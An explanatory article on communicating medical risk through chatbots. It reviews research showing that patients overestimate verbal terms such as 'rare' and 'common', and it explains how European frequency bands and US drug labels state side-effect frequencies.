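# How medical AI assistants should communicate risks and frequencies to patients

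## What must a statement of medical risk tell a patient?

Medical risk communication means telling people how likely the outcomes of a disease, test or treatment are, so that they can decide what to do. Patients have long received this information from doctors, pharmacists and the leaflets in medicine boxes, and they now get a growing share of it from medical AI assistants. A medical AI assistant, or chatbot for short, is a conversational program that uses a language model to answer patients' health questions. It may be a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT or one made for health.

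The news agency AP (2026) described a 42-year-old woman in Texas who consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor when she has a question about a symptom from her weight-loss injections. Suppose a patient like her reads about a side effect that the leaflet calls "rare", asks a chatbot whether she should worry, and learns only that the effect is indeed rare. "Rare" is a verbal probability term, a word or phrase that states a likelihood without a number. She has to guess the number, and *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten trials, found that patients tend to guess too high. Professionals also disagree about what number the word means. Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025) advises doctors, "Stop saying 'rare.' Say '2 in 100'", yet European drug regulators call a side effect of that frequency "common". Even if everyone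 agreed on a figure, she would still need to know how bad the effect is, which patients the count covers, how long they took the drug, and how many of them would have had the same trouble without it.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 20% to understand lab results. The share using them for health falls from 44% among people under 30 to 17% among those aged 65 and over, who take the most medicines. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults use chatbots for any purpose, so roughly two in three chatbot users bring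 them health questions.

Other polls found similar rates of use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year; 19% had used it to understand or compare treatments for a physical condition. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor. Many of the others may have heard nothing more about a risk after the chatbot described it. A second KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. West Health (2026), working with the polling company Gallup, surveyed adults in late 2025 and found that one in four, equivalent to more than 66 million people, had done so in the past 30 days.

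These percentages differ partly because some of the questions cover any past use, while others cover only the past year or the past 30 days. None of them shows how many people ask how likely something is. The closest figure is second-hand. eMarketer's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that a December 2025 survey by the firm Rock Health found that 55% of people who use chatbots for health use them to check prescription drugs and side effects.

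### The parts of a complete statement

A fuller answer to the patient with the leaflet might read as follows, with invented figures. "Of 100 adults who take the drug for a year, about 3 get an itchy rash, which clears within two weeks of stopping. Of 100 similar adults who take a dummy pill for a year, about 1 gets such a rash. These figures come from two trials with a total of 4,000 people." These three sentences cover the outcome and its severity, the people, the period, the risk with and without the drug, and the evidence.

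A statement of risk must first describe the outcome, because a probability means little until the patient knows what it refers to. Herxheimer (2005), in *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks*, complained that people often say "risk" when they mean "harm". This confuses how likely something is with how bad it is. He described any harm or benefit by its nature (including how intense it is, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible), its probability, its importance to the person who experiences it, and what can be done to prevent or limit the harm or increase the benefit. His example is tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug whose long-term use can deepen the voice, usually permanently. Doctors, manufacturers and regulators had largely ignored this effect as trivial, and most women are not bothered by it, but for a singer it is a disaster. A chatbot cannot know that a patient sings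 unless she mentions it, so it must describe the effect concretely enough for her to judge whether it matters to her, rather than just say "mild side effects".

A statement of risk must also give its reference class, which is the group of people and the period to which the risk applies. In "30% of people get side effects", "people" could mean everyone who takes the drug, the volunteers in one trial, or only those on the highest dose. In conversation, speakers easily shorten the sentence to "a 30% chance of side effects", which doesn't mention people at all. A listener may take this to mean 30% of patients or 30% of the times she takes the pill.

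Patients can misunderstand a percentage when they aren't told what it is a percentage of. In *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, Gigerenzer and Galesic (2012) describe a psychiatrist who told patients that if they took the antidepressant fluoxetine, they had "a 30-50% chance of developing a sexual problem". Many thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. When he instead told patients that three to five of every 10 people he prescribed the drug to had a sexual problem, they became less anxious about taking it. Because this was only one clinician's experience, Gigerenzer and Galesic asked 190 adults in Berlin what the original sentence meant. Nearly three-quarters of those aged 18 to 35 chose the intended meaning. Only about a third of those aged 60 to 77 did, and another third thought it referred to a percentage of sexual encounters.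 Some in both groups thought that sex would be 30% to 50% less enjoyable.

Gigerenzer and Galesic blame the sentence rather than the readers, because numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, made "next to no difference". That is fair for the older group, where 38% of the more numerate and 33% of the less numerate chose the intended reading. The gap among the younger adults, 78% to 65%, is harder to dismiss, although the groups are too small to settle whether numeracy mattered (one had 21 people). Even so, more than a fifth of the more numerate younger adults misread a sentence that a psychiatrist had used for years.

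Many cancer patients also misunderstand risks stated as percentages. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018) asked Australian outpatients what "a 30% chance of long-term side-effects" from a drug means. Of the 204 who answered, 61% chose only the correct statement, that 3 out of every 10 people who take the drug will have long-term side-effects, and 30% chose only wrong statements.

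Adding a few words to name the reference class fixes most of this, though Gigerenzer and Galesic concede that some patients misread a risk even then. This is standard advice for patient decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that set out a patient's options for a medical choice. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021) tell developers to specify the population, the period and a consistent denominator. Developers do not always comply. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* gave one aid the lowest possible mark for how well it identified the group its probabilities apply to.

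A statement of risk must give the period it covers, because a risk can be several times higher over a longer period. Bonner and colleagues give the example "Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". Without "every year", a patient might conclude that she has a 10% chance of developing diabetes in her whole lifetime, as Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) warn in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. If the yearly risk stayed at 10% for everyone still free of the disease, 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, would develop it within ten years. The period also matters for side effects. A reaction that occurs in the first week and one that builds up over ten years of treatment may both affect 3 in 100 people, but a patient who needs the drug for a month has much less reason to worry about the second.

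### The risk without the drug, and the risk with it

Baseline risk is the risk without the treatment or exposure. Package leaflets seldom give it. Mühlbauer and Mühlhauser (2015), in *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets*, point out that German and British leaflets carried no explicit notice that a listed side effect may not be caused by the drug, and that lay readers often assume it is. Headaches and tiredness occur in any large group of people, including one taking a placebo. If 10 in 100 people on a drug get headaches and 9 in 100 on a placebo do, the drug accounts for about one of the ten.

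The size of a risk is commonly expressed in two ways. Absolute risk is the share of a defined group that has the outcome in a defined period. Relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Gigerenzer and Galesic quote a Mayo Clinic page on an analysis by the US drug regulator, in which about 4% of children taking antidepressants developed suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% of children taking a placebo. The relative risk is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so a journalist could truthfully report that the drugs double the risk. The absolute difference is 2 percentage points, or 2 more children in every 100. A drug that raised a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 would also double it, but would add only 2 cases in every 10,000 people. Only the absolute figures show the difference between these two drugs. Trevena and colleagues recommend absolute figures because relative ones tend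 to make effects look larger and reduce people's understanding.

A simple frequency gives a single risk as a count out of a round number. In this form, the Mayo Clinic's figures are 4 in 100 children on the drug and 2 in 100 on placebo. This makes the reference class clear but not the period, because the quoted passage omits how long the trials lasted. A chatbot that draws on such a page has to find the missing information elsewhere or tell the patient that it is missing.

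Trevena and colleagues report that in trials of decision aids, people who received numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risk as people who did not. Without the baseline, this relative figure does not show how many people ended up well informed. Bonner and colleagues, who write standards for presenting probabilities, think the case for making numbers available is strong. They find it less clear that a number must always come first, since some readers cannot tell whether "9%" is good or bad. This is a much stronger reason to explain the number than to leave it out, particularly in a conversation, where the patient can ask what it means.

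### How good the evidence is

Any risk figure involves two kinds of uncertainty, which Trevena and colleagues call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of future events. Even with a perfect estimate of 3 in 100, a patient cannot know whether she will be one of the three. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. The true figure may be 1 in 100 or 6 in 100 because the studies were small or poor. More research reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

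Evidence on harms is usually worse than evidence on benefits. Herxheimer gives several reasons: researchers study harms far less, companies hesitate to pay for further work once a drug is on sale, and many harms are uncommon and unforeseen, so someone has to notice them before anyone can count them. A trial can also miss a harm by chance. If none of 300 people in a trial has a certain reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so "no cases in the trial" is much weaker reassurance than it sounds.

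How to convey this uncertainty to patients is the least settled part of the statement, and nobody has yet established the best method. Bonner and colleagues advise caution with ranges such as "between 1 and 6 in 100" because people can find them upsetting and hard to understand. Plainly stating the source and size of the studies, as in the invented example above, at least avoids making a guess look like a measurement.

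### Medical risk, model confidence and the risk of relying on AI

A chatbot introduces uncertainties that a leaflet does not. It uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, which writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece, given the text so far, picks one, and repeats. The company that runs the chatbot can steer its answers with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. These instructions might require the chatbot to give the risk of side effects as numbers.

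Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug "probably" causes a rash in 3 in 100 people, above a footer warning that AI can make mistakes. The "3 in 100" is the chance that a patient gets a rash, "probably" expresses the model's confidence in its answer, and the footer is about the risk of relying on AI at all. Each of these can be high or low regardless of the others. For example, a model can be almost certain, and correct, that a side effect occurs in 1 in 10,000 people, but it can also state a wrong figure confidently.

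Ordinary English makes it easy to confuse how often a drug causes a side effect with how likely it is that the drug causes it at all. "It is unlikely that this drug causes hair loss" could mean that few patients lose their hair, or that the drug probably causes no hair loss in anyone. A patient who is losing hair needs to know which is meant. The model's confidence also differs from the quality of the medical evidence, because a model can report a poorly supported estimate accurately or misstate a well-supported one.

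The footer warning that AI can make mistakes has its own research literature. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether fuller warnings about AI change people's trust in it and their confidence in deciding when to rely on it. Such warnings may help a patient decide whether to ask a chatbot about a side effect such as a rash, but they don't tell her how likely the rash is or how much it would matter if it occurred. Decades of research on risk words and numbers address those questions.

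## How do patients interpret words such as "rare" and "common"?

Since at least 1967, researchers have asked people what percentage a word such as "rare" or "likely" means to them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that asked lay people this question about health risks, or asked whether they preferred words or numbers. All the studies were in English, and 26 came from the United Kingdom or the United States. Together they covered 145 verbal terms, but only 19 appeared in three or more studies.

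### What percentages people attach to the words

In twenty-four of the studies, participants answered with a number. Andreadis and colleagues could combine only the studies that reported the spread of these answers, which is needed to estimate how precise each study's mean is. For each word, they averaged the study means, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true mean varies from study to study. This is reasonable because students reading about an ear infection may interpret "rare" differently from patients awaiting surgery. The table shows the results for nine terms, and its last column is based on only four studies.

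| Term | Studies pooled | Pooled mean (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest study mean | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 7 | 10% (8–12%) | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Uncommon | 4 | 18% (13–22%) | 13–23% | 0–90% |
| Unlikely | 6 | 18% (15–21%) | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 6 | 43% (37–50%) | 37–62% | not reported |
| Common | 6 | 59% (50–67%) | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Very common | 3 | 60% (42–78%) | 39–72% | 5–100% |
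| Probable | 5 | 70% (67–73%) | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 6 | 72% (70–74%) | 66–94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 3 | 84% (79–89%) | 75–93% | 20–100% |

European medicine leaflets use "rare" for risks of 0.01% to 0.1% and "common" for risks of 1% to 10%. On average, readers' estimates are at least 100 times too high for "rare" and about six times the top of the range for "common". A patient who reads that a rash is "common" may expect most users to get one, when the actual risk is perhaps 3 in 100.

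Individual answers for the two words overlap almost completely. At least one person took "rare" to mean 80%, and at least one took "common" to mean 10%. Most readers probably still rank the words correctly, as the pooled means are 49 percentage points apart. Andreadis and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the studies give no assurance that patients will see a "common" outcome as likelier than a "rare" one. A range shows only the two most extreme answers, and different people gave them. The main problem is that a writer who uses "rare" can't know whether a particular reader will think of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5.

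*People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) reports a survey of 1,003 adults aged 18 to 65 in England. Each respondent imagined reading a sentence such as "nausea is common" in the leaflet for an unnamed drug, and estimated how many of 10,000 users would have the problem. Half of them answered about mild effects (headache or nausea) and half about severe ones (seizures or difficulty breathing). Only 16% put "common" within the official range, while 73% went above it. For "rare", 22% were within the range and 70% above it. Respondents did well only with "very common", which 78% got right, but that term is easy to get right because it covers everything above 10%.

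Some respondents took "common" to mean a smaller risk than others meant by "uncommon". About 11% put "common" at 1 in 100 or less, while 48% put "uncommon" above 1 in 100. So in at least 1 in 20 random pairs of respondents, the first person's "common" would be a smaller risk than the second person's "uncommon".

Webster and colleagues tested 19 terms in all, including "likely", "fair chance" and "extremely low chance". The answers fell into two clusters. People gave similar answers for "very common", "common", "likely", "high chance" and even "fair chance", mostly above 1 in 10. For "uncommon", "rare", "unlikely" and "low chance", most answers were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Adverbs such as "very" made almost no difference. People seem to sort all these terms into "likely" and "not likely". If so, better synonyms won't make a five-step scale work. The survey left out people over 65,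 and only about a tenth of the panel members who received the invitation opened it, but these gaps seem unlikely to account for errors of this size.

Some of the error may come from how researchers ask the question. On a scale of whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is ten times the top of the official range for "rare". Andreadis and colleagues describe a survey that gave 262 women at breast cancer follow-up visits options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". Webster and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a count out of 10,000, but most people still answered far too high.

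Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, tested the opposite direction by giving arthritis patients frequencies and asking which word fitted. Most called 1 in 200 "common" and 1 in 4,000 "uncommon", whereas the official European terms are "uncommon" and "rare". Patients who use words this way would underestimate risks described in the official terms. The hundredfold overestimate of "rare" therefore depends partly on the method. A fairer test gives some people a word and others a number, then asks everyone the same question.

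### Trials that compare words with numbers

Büchter and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials in which participants read short leaflets about a drug. The leaflets differed only in whether they gave the frequency of a side effect as a word or a number. Participants who read the word gave higher estimates than those who read the number, by an average of 32 percentage points for "very common", 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Those who read the number also tended to overestimate the frequency, but by much less.

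On six-point scales, people who read numbers were also about half a point more satisfied with the information than people who read words. They were more willing to take the medicine, by 1.5 points when the side effect was "very common", 0.9 when it was "common" and 0.4 when it was "rare". The words were putting people off by making the risk seem higher than it was. Willingness is not a goal in itself, since a patient may have good reasons to refuse a drug.

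All ten trials came from two British research groups, used convenience samples and measured reactions within minutes of reading. Nearly all asked healthy volunteers or website visitors to imagine being prescribed a medicine. One exception recruited 120 people at heart rehabilitation clinics in Leeds who were taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, after a heart attack or heart surgery. Each patient read about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. Of those who read about constipation, half read that it was "common" and half read "2.5%". Of those who read about pancreatitis, half read "rare" and half read "0.04%". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes this trial in its review.

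Patients who read that constipation was "common" estimated its likelihood at 34% on average, while those who read the number estimated 8%. For pancreatitis, the average estimate was 18% among patients who read the word and 2% among those who read "0.04%". Even the 2% estimate is about fifty times the stated risk, but the average exaggerates the error, because in a group of about 30 people a single answer of 50% raises the mean by more than 1.5 points. The words also left patients with a more negative view of a drug they were already taking. The trial is weakened by the fact that the researcher knew which version each patient would get, but when Büchter and colleagues left it out of their analysis, the results did not change.

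A more recent American trial shows that how much a word misleads patients depends on the true risk. In *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* (2023), 939 adults read about three "common" side effects of COVID-19 vaccination, described either in words or in numbers. Those who read the word estimated the risk of headache at 45%, fatigue at 50% and fever at 41%. Those who read the numbers estimated 41%, 45% and 15%. People gave "common" roughly the same meaning each time, so the word raised estimates only slightly for headache and fatigue but nearly tripled the estimate for fever. Patients who saw only the word could not have known that fever was much less frequent than the other two.

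### Why readings of the same word differ

Writers and readers may judge "common" against different things. Someone who writes leaflets sees long lists of side effects, most of which affect very few users, so a side effect that affects 3% seems common. A patient is more likely to compare it with everyday events such as colds and headaches. Webster and colleagues suggest that people also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example. A headache is easier to recall than a seizure because far more people have had one.

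The severity of an effect may also influence how people interpret these words. In one survey, 81% of respondents overestimated "common" when it described a mild effect and 65% when it described a severe one. But the mild effects were also more familiar, so familiarity may explain the difference. The differences were modest in the pooled data of Andreadis and colleagues, where "common" averaged 50% for mild events and 43% for severe ones, and "rare" averaged 14% and 10%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. These differences explain very little of the variation in individual answers, which ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare".

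Listeners also draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. Andreadis and colleagues cite an experiment in which polite speakers tended to convey lower risks than blunter ones. A patient who suspects her doctor of softening bad news may take "possible" to mean a higher risk than she otherwise would. Wording can also focus attention on an outcome happening or not happening. "There is a small chance of a cure" and "a cure is unlikely" could both describe a 10% chance, but the first sounds more hopeful. Simply listing a side effect may suggest that it happens often enough to be worth mentioning.

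### Do alarming words cause symptoms?

Patients who expect a symptom are more likely to report it, even after taking a dummy pill. Researchers call this the nocebo effect. If the word "common" makes patients expect side effects that few people taking the drug get, it might cause some of those side effects.

*A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (Smith, Webster and Rubin, 2020) rated the evidence that words raise expectations of side effects more than numbers do as "good". Of the eight studies of moderate or good quality, five found the effect, two had mixed results and one found no effect. That rating requires support from at least 80% of studies, so it holds only if the mixed results count as support. The study that found no effect involved 141 patients in Saudi Arabia whose doctors had just prescribed them an acne drug, while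 several of the others used invented scenarios. Wording may affect real patients less, perhaps because they pay closer attention or already have firm ideas about the drug.

Overestimating how many people get a side effect is also different from expecting to get it oneself. In a companion paper on the same English survey, *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence...*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) report that 45% of respondents thought a "common" side effect of a new drug was likely or very likely to happen to them. The figure was 8% for "uncommon" and 6% for "rare". The question gave a number beside each word, so the words alone do not explain these expectations. Respondents who had overestimated what "common" or "rare" means were no more likely than accurate ones to expect the side effect themselves, and those who had overestimated "very rare" were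 less likely to. People who felt sensitive to medicines, or believed that medicines do harm, were more likely to expect side effects. Correcting patients' estimates may therefore reassure them less than one might hope.

Evidence that expectations then produce symptoms is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which cancer patients who expected side effects from chemotherapy later had more of them. But patients who have often felt sick on medication have good reason to expect it again, so these studies cannot show that the expectation was the cause. Experiments can settle this, but Yang and colleagues found only one randomised trial of regulated medicine information that measured symptoms. Among people who took a placebo, 54.5% of those who read standard side-effect information blamed the tablet for a symptom, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive version. The size of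 the effect is unclear, because the review gives an odds ratio of 0.66 for this trial, while these percentages imply a stronger effect, with an odds ratio of 0.54. The trial also did not compare words with numbers.

Newer experiments have added little support for the claim that replacing words such as "common" with numbers would spare patients side effects. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a dummy pain-relief cream. They told some that 60% of users get an itch and told a control group nothing about itching. Those warned expected itching more, with average estimates of 42% and 51% in two groups against 25% in the control group, but did not report more of it. The cream may have been a poor choice, since creams usually soothe itching. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (2026)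 reviews experiments with patients and finds mixed results. Men told about a prostate drug's sexual side effects reported more of one of them, while stronger warnings before acupuncture for back pain made no significant difference. *The “Are You OK?” Paradox* (2026), a broader review, finds that detailed warnings are consistently associated with more reported symptoms. None of these experiments replaced "common" with a number and then counted symptoms, so the claim is plausible but untested.

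### The case for words, and what patients prefer

Health professionals often describe risks in words rather than numbers. Andreadis and colleagues cite one survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests, and another in which family doctors used numbers or graphs in 27% of conversations about heart risk. Of the 198 decision aids examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* (2024), 49 used words alone in at least one section.

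Some people defend words such as "rare" and "common" on the grounds that they convey the gist. A patient may not care whether a risk is 0.04% or 0.1%, as long as she understands that she probably won't get the side effect. "Rare" conveys this fairly well, since most readers class it as "not likely". Knowing only that is less adequate when the harm is serious, because someone might accept a 0.04% risk of pancreatitis but refuse a 10% risk. "Common" doesn't convey even the gist, because readers class it as "likely", although leaflets use it for side effects that at least 90% of users don't get.

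Few of the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed recorded enough about their participants to show whether words serve less numerate patients better than numbers, as some defenders of words argue. Across participants generally, words misled people more than numbers did, although many people misunderstood numbers too. In the trials that reported it, between 9% and 50% of the people who read a number gave a correct estimate afterwards. Well-educated people also misinterpreted the words. In the English survey, graduates were more likely than respondents without academic qualifications to overestimate "common". This doesn't mean that the respondents without qualifications, of whom there were only 44, understood the terms better. They gave lower estimates in general, and were also less likely to place "very common" above 10%.

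The case for using words instead of numbers is stronger when nobody has a reliable figure. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) points out that people often attach numbers to their own guesses, and that these numbers tend to be overconfident. Telling patients that nobody has measured a risk is better than making up a figure such as "5%". But the lack of a figure hardly justifies calling the risk "rare", because patients will turn that word into a number anyway.

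Andreadis and colleagues have data on whether patients prefer words or numbers from 12 groups of people. In ten of the groups, a majority (54% to 95%) preferred numbers, either alone or together with words. Small majorities preferred words in the other two groups, 53% of mothers asked about the care of newborns and 52% of women at breast cancer follow-up visits.

This count slightly overstates the preference for numbers, because it includes everyone who wanted both numbers and words. In five of the six groups that could choose both, a majority wanted words, either alone or with numbers. Among the Australian cancer patients whom Carey and colleagues surveyed, for example, 38% wanted both, 28% wanted words alone and 16% wanted numbers alone. No more than 30% of patients in any of the six groups wanted words alone.

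It is unclear how firm this conclusion is. In a 2025 review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2021 review, judged the evidence on patients' preferences among words, graphics and numbers to be weak. Preferences also differ between groups. Cheung and colleagues found that the preference for frequencies rose with education, and that patients with primary schooling or less had almost no preference among the three formats offered.

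Whether patients prefer words or numbers may also depend on what is being estimated. In one survey of 352 cancer patients and survivors, 80% endorsed a description in words for a hypothetical estimate of survival, and 53% endorsed a number. Andreadis and colleagues left this survey out of their count because respondents could endorse more than one format. Some patients may want an exact figure for how often a pill causes a rash but not for their chance of being alive in five years.

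## How do regulators define "common" and "rare"?

European drug regulators define each of these words as a numerical range, called a frequency band. Companies use the bands in the summary of product characteristics, which gives doctors and pharmacists detailed facts about a medicine, and in the package leaflet, which restates those facts for patients. The table shows the bands from the European Commission's 2009 guideline on the summary, alongside the leaflet wording from a draft template by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

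| Term | Share of users affected | Wording for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |
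| Not known | no estimate possible | frequency cannot be estimated from the available data |

"Common", "uncommon" and "rare" each span a tenfold range. "Very common" has no upper limit, so side effects that occur in 12% and 70% of users get the same label.

### Where the bands came from

The bands began as a convention for information written mainly for doctors and pharmacists. In the early 1990s the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brought together a working group from eight drug companies, the regulators of eight countries and the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala. The group wanted each company to keep one core set of safety facts about each drug as the basis for its official documents in every country. Its report, *Guidelines for Preparing Core Clinical Safety Information on Drugs* (1995), recommended that companies put each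 reaction in a standard frequency category whenever they could, and proposed the five numerical bands in the table, with "very common" and "very rare" as optional.

The group recommended these ranges without testing what doctors, let alone patients, understood by the words. The European Commission nevertheless recommended the same five terms for patient leaflets in a guideline of September 1998. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reported four studies, with more than 750 participants, in which the terms led to "gross overestimation of risk". It advised against using them until researchers knew more about how patients who take the drugs interpret the terms.

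The terms remained in use. The European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* replaced the 1998 version in January 2009, but the stated reason was a change in European law. The 2009 guideline on the summary kept all five bands. Leaflets did gain numbers beside the words, as British regulators had also recommended.

The EMA's template sets out the headings and standard phrases for leaflets. *Update of the QRD template* (Buch, 2025), a presentation by the agency's labelling office, dates the template to 1996 and its last major revision to 2011. EMA (2024) published version 10.4, which AdHoc Translations, a company that works with the template, still described as current in 2026. A draft of version 11, open for consultation until the end of August 2025, keeps the five frequency words and their numbers. EFPIA (2025), the European drug companies' federation,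 welcomed many of the draft's changes but called them an interim update until a fuller revision shortens the leaflet.

### How a side effect gets its band

A company first has to decide whether a reaction belongs on the list. Under the European Commission's guideline, the company should include a reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug causes it. It might base that judgement on a higher rate among users than in a comparison group, or on careful study of individual cases.

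The company then estimates how often the reaction occurs, preferably by pooling trials that compared the drug with a placebo. If those trials are too few or too small, it can use trials that compared the drug with another drug or had no comparison group. The patients should have taken the recommended dose for the recommended time. The company should also combine reports that describe the same problem under different names. Otherwise a drug that makes 3% of users sleepy could appear to cause "sedation", "somnolence" and "drowsiness" in 1% each.

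The band depends on the crude rate, which is the share of all users who had the reaction, whatever its cause. The company does not subtract the placebo rate. In a specimen table in the second edition of the CIOMS guidelines, dizziness affected 1.3% of people on the drug and 1.2% on placebo. The crude rate makes dizziness "common", although the drug would account for only about 1 extra case in every 1,000 users. The placebo group in the table has 80 people, so its 1.2% is a single person, and a real company would need far more data to estimate the difference. The Commission allows but does not require companies to state the placebo rate as well when a serious or frequent reaction also occurs on placebo.

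There is a practical reason not to subtract the placebo rate. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* points out that reliable evidence of cause is often unobtainable for side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000, because a trial would need an enormous number of participants. It suggests giving information on causation for side effects that occur in at least 1% of people. That would cover the "common" and "very common" bands, where a patient is most likely to blame the drug for an ordinary headache.

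Companies also base frequency bands on different periods. They should use the most representative length of treatment, which might be a week, three months or a year. A reaction that affects 0.5% of users in the first three months and 1.5% over a year could therefore be "uncommon" or "common". The leaflet's standard wording doesn't state the period, so a patient cannot tell which one the company used.

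Many serious reactions are discovered only after a drug goes on sale, when doctors and patients report them to regulators or companies. These spontaneous reports are a poor guide to frequency, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or exactly how many people took the drug. CIOMS accepted that estimates for reactions rarer than "common" would often have to rely on such reports, and asked companies to name the source. The second edition added that these figures are only reporting rates, but the European Commission tells companies not to use reporting rates to choose a frequency band at all.

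Instead, the company looks again at the studies that could have detected the reaction. If none of the n participants had it, the company takes 3/n as the highest plausible risk. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p reaches 3/n. In the Commission's example, none of 3,600 people had the reaction, so the highest plausible risk is 3/3,600, or 1 in 1,200, which is in the "rare" band.

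Under this method, the band depends on the size of the studies as well as on the risk. If the company had studied only 2,000 people, the limit would have been 1 in 667 and the same reaction would have been "uncommon". With 200 people, it would have been 1 in 67, or "common". A company needs more than 30,000 participants to call a reaction "very rare" when none of them had it. "Rare" in a leaflet can therefore mean either that 1 in 2,000 trial participants had the reaction, or that none did and someone reported a case later.

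"Not known" is for exceptional cases in which the frequency can't be estimated from the available data. The risk could be high or low, so a chatbot that replaces "not known" with "rare" is making up a fact.

### What "up to 1 in 10" does to a risk of 2.5%

Suppose 2.5% of people who take a drug get constipation. The leaflet calls this "common" and adds that it may affect up to 1 in 10 people. A careful reader could reasonably take the upper limit as the risk and expect 100 cases among 1,000 users instead of 25, a fourfold overestimate. The overestimate would be tenfold if the true figure were 1%, but only slight if it were 9%.

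The EMA tells companies not to give a range with both limits, although it would be more accurate. In user testing, people had trouble with wording such as "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10". If the company has a good estimate, the simplest solution is to print it in the leaflet. The summary for doctors can already include such figures. In the Commission's sample text for that summary, dizziness and headache each affect about 6% of patients. The patient leaflet for the same drug might give only "up to 1 in 10".

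Several of these rules raise the stated risk. When sources disagree, the company normally uses the one with the highest frequency. It does not subtract the placebo rate, it uses the highest plausible risk for a reaction that no trial detected, and it then gives patients the top of the frequency band. Poor recording of side effects in trials can lower the stated risk. Erring on the high side makes sense for a list of warnings, where missing a danger is worse than exaggerating one, but it makes the list less useful to a patient who wants to weigh a side effect against a benefit.

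### American labels and "rare" diseases

The United States has no official numerical scale for "common" or "rare" side effects. Federal rules require prescribing information, the US counterpart of the European summary, to give the rate of each of the more frequent reactions for both the drug and the comparator, such as a placebo, unless the rates are unavailable or would be misleading. A summary at the top lists the most frequent reactions and the cut-off the company used to select them, for example 5%. The cut-off for "most common" can therefore differ between drugs, but the summary states it.

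In its 2023 guidance on consumer advertising, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends stating benefits and risks as absolute frequencies or percentages. The guidance is not binding and covers only companies' promotional material. The FDA also differs from European practice on which symptoms to list. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports that the FDA recommends leaving out symptoms when solid evidence shows that the drug does not cause them.

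American patients may not benefit from the better numbers in the doctors' document. Yang and colleagues note that only some prescription medicines come with a Medication Guide, an FDA-approved leaflet for patients, and that a proposed one-page document would replace a patchwork of pharmacy handouts. The large US studies in their review found that existing materials were often too long and hard to read.

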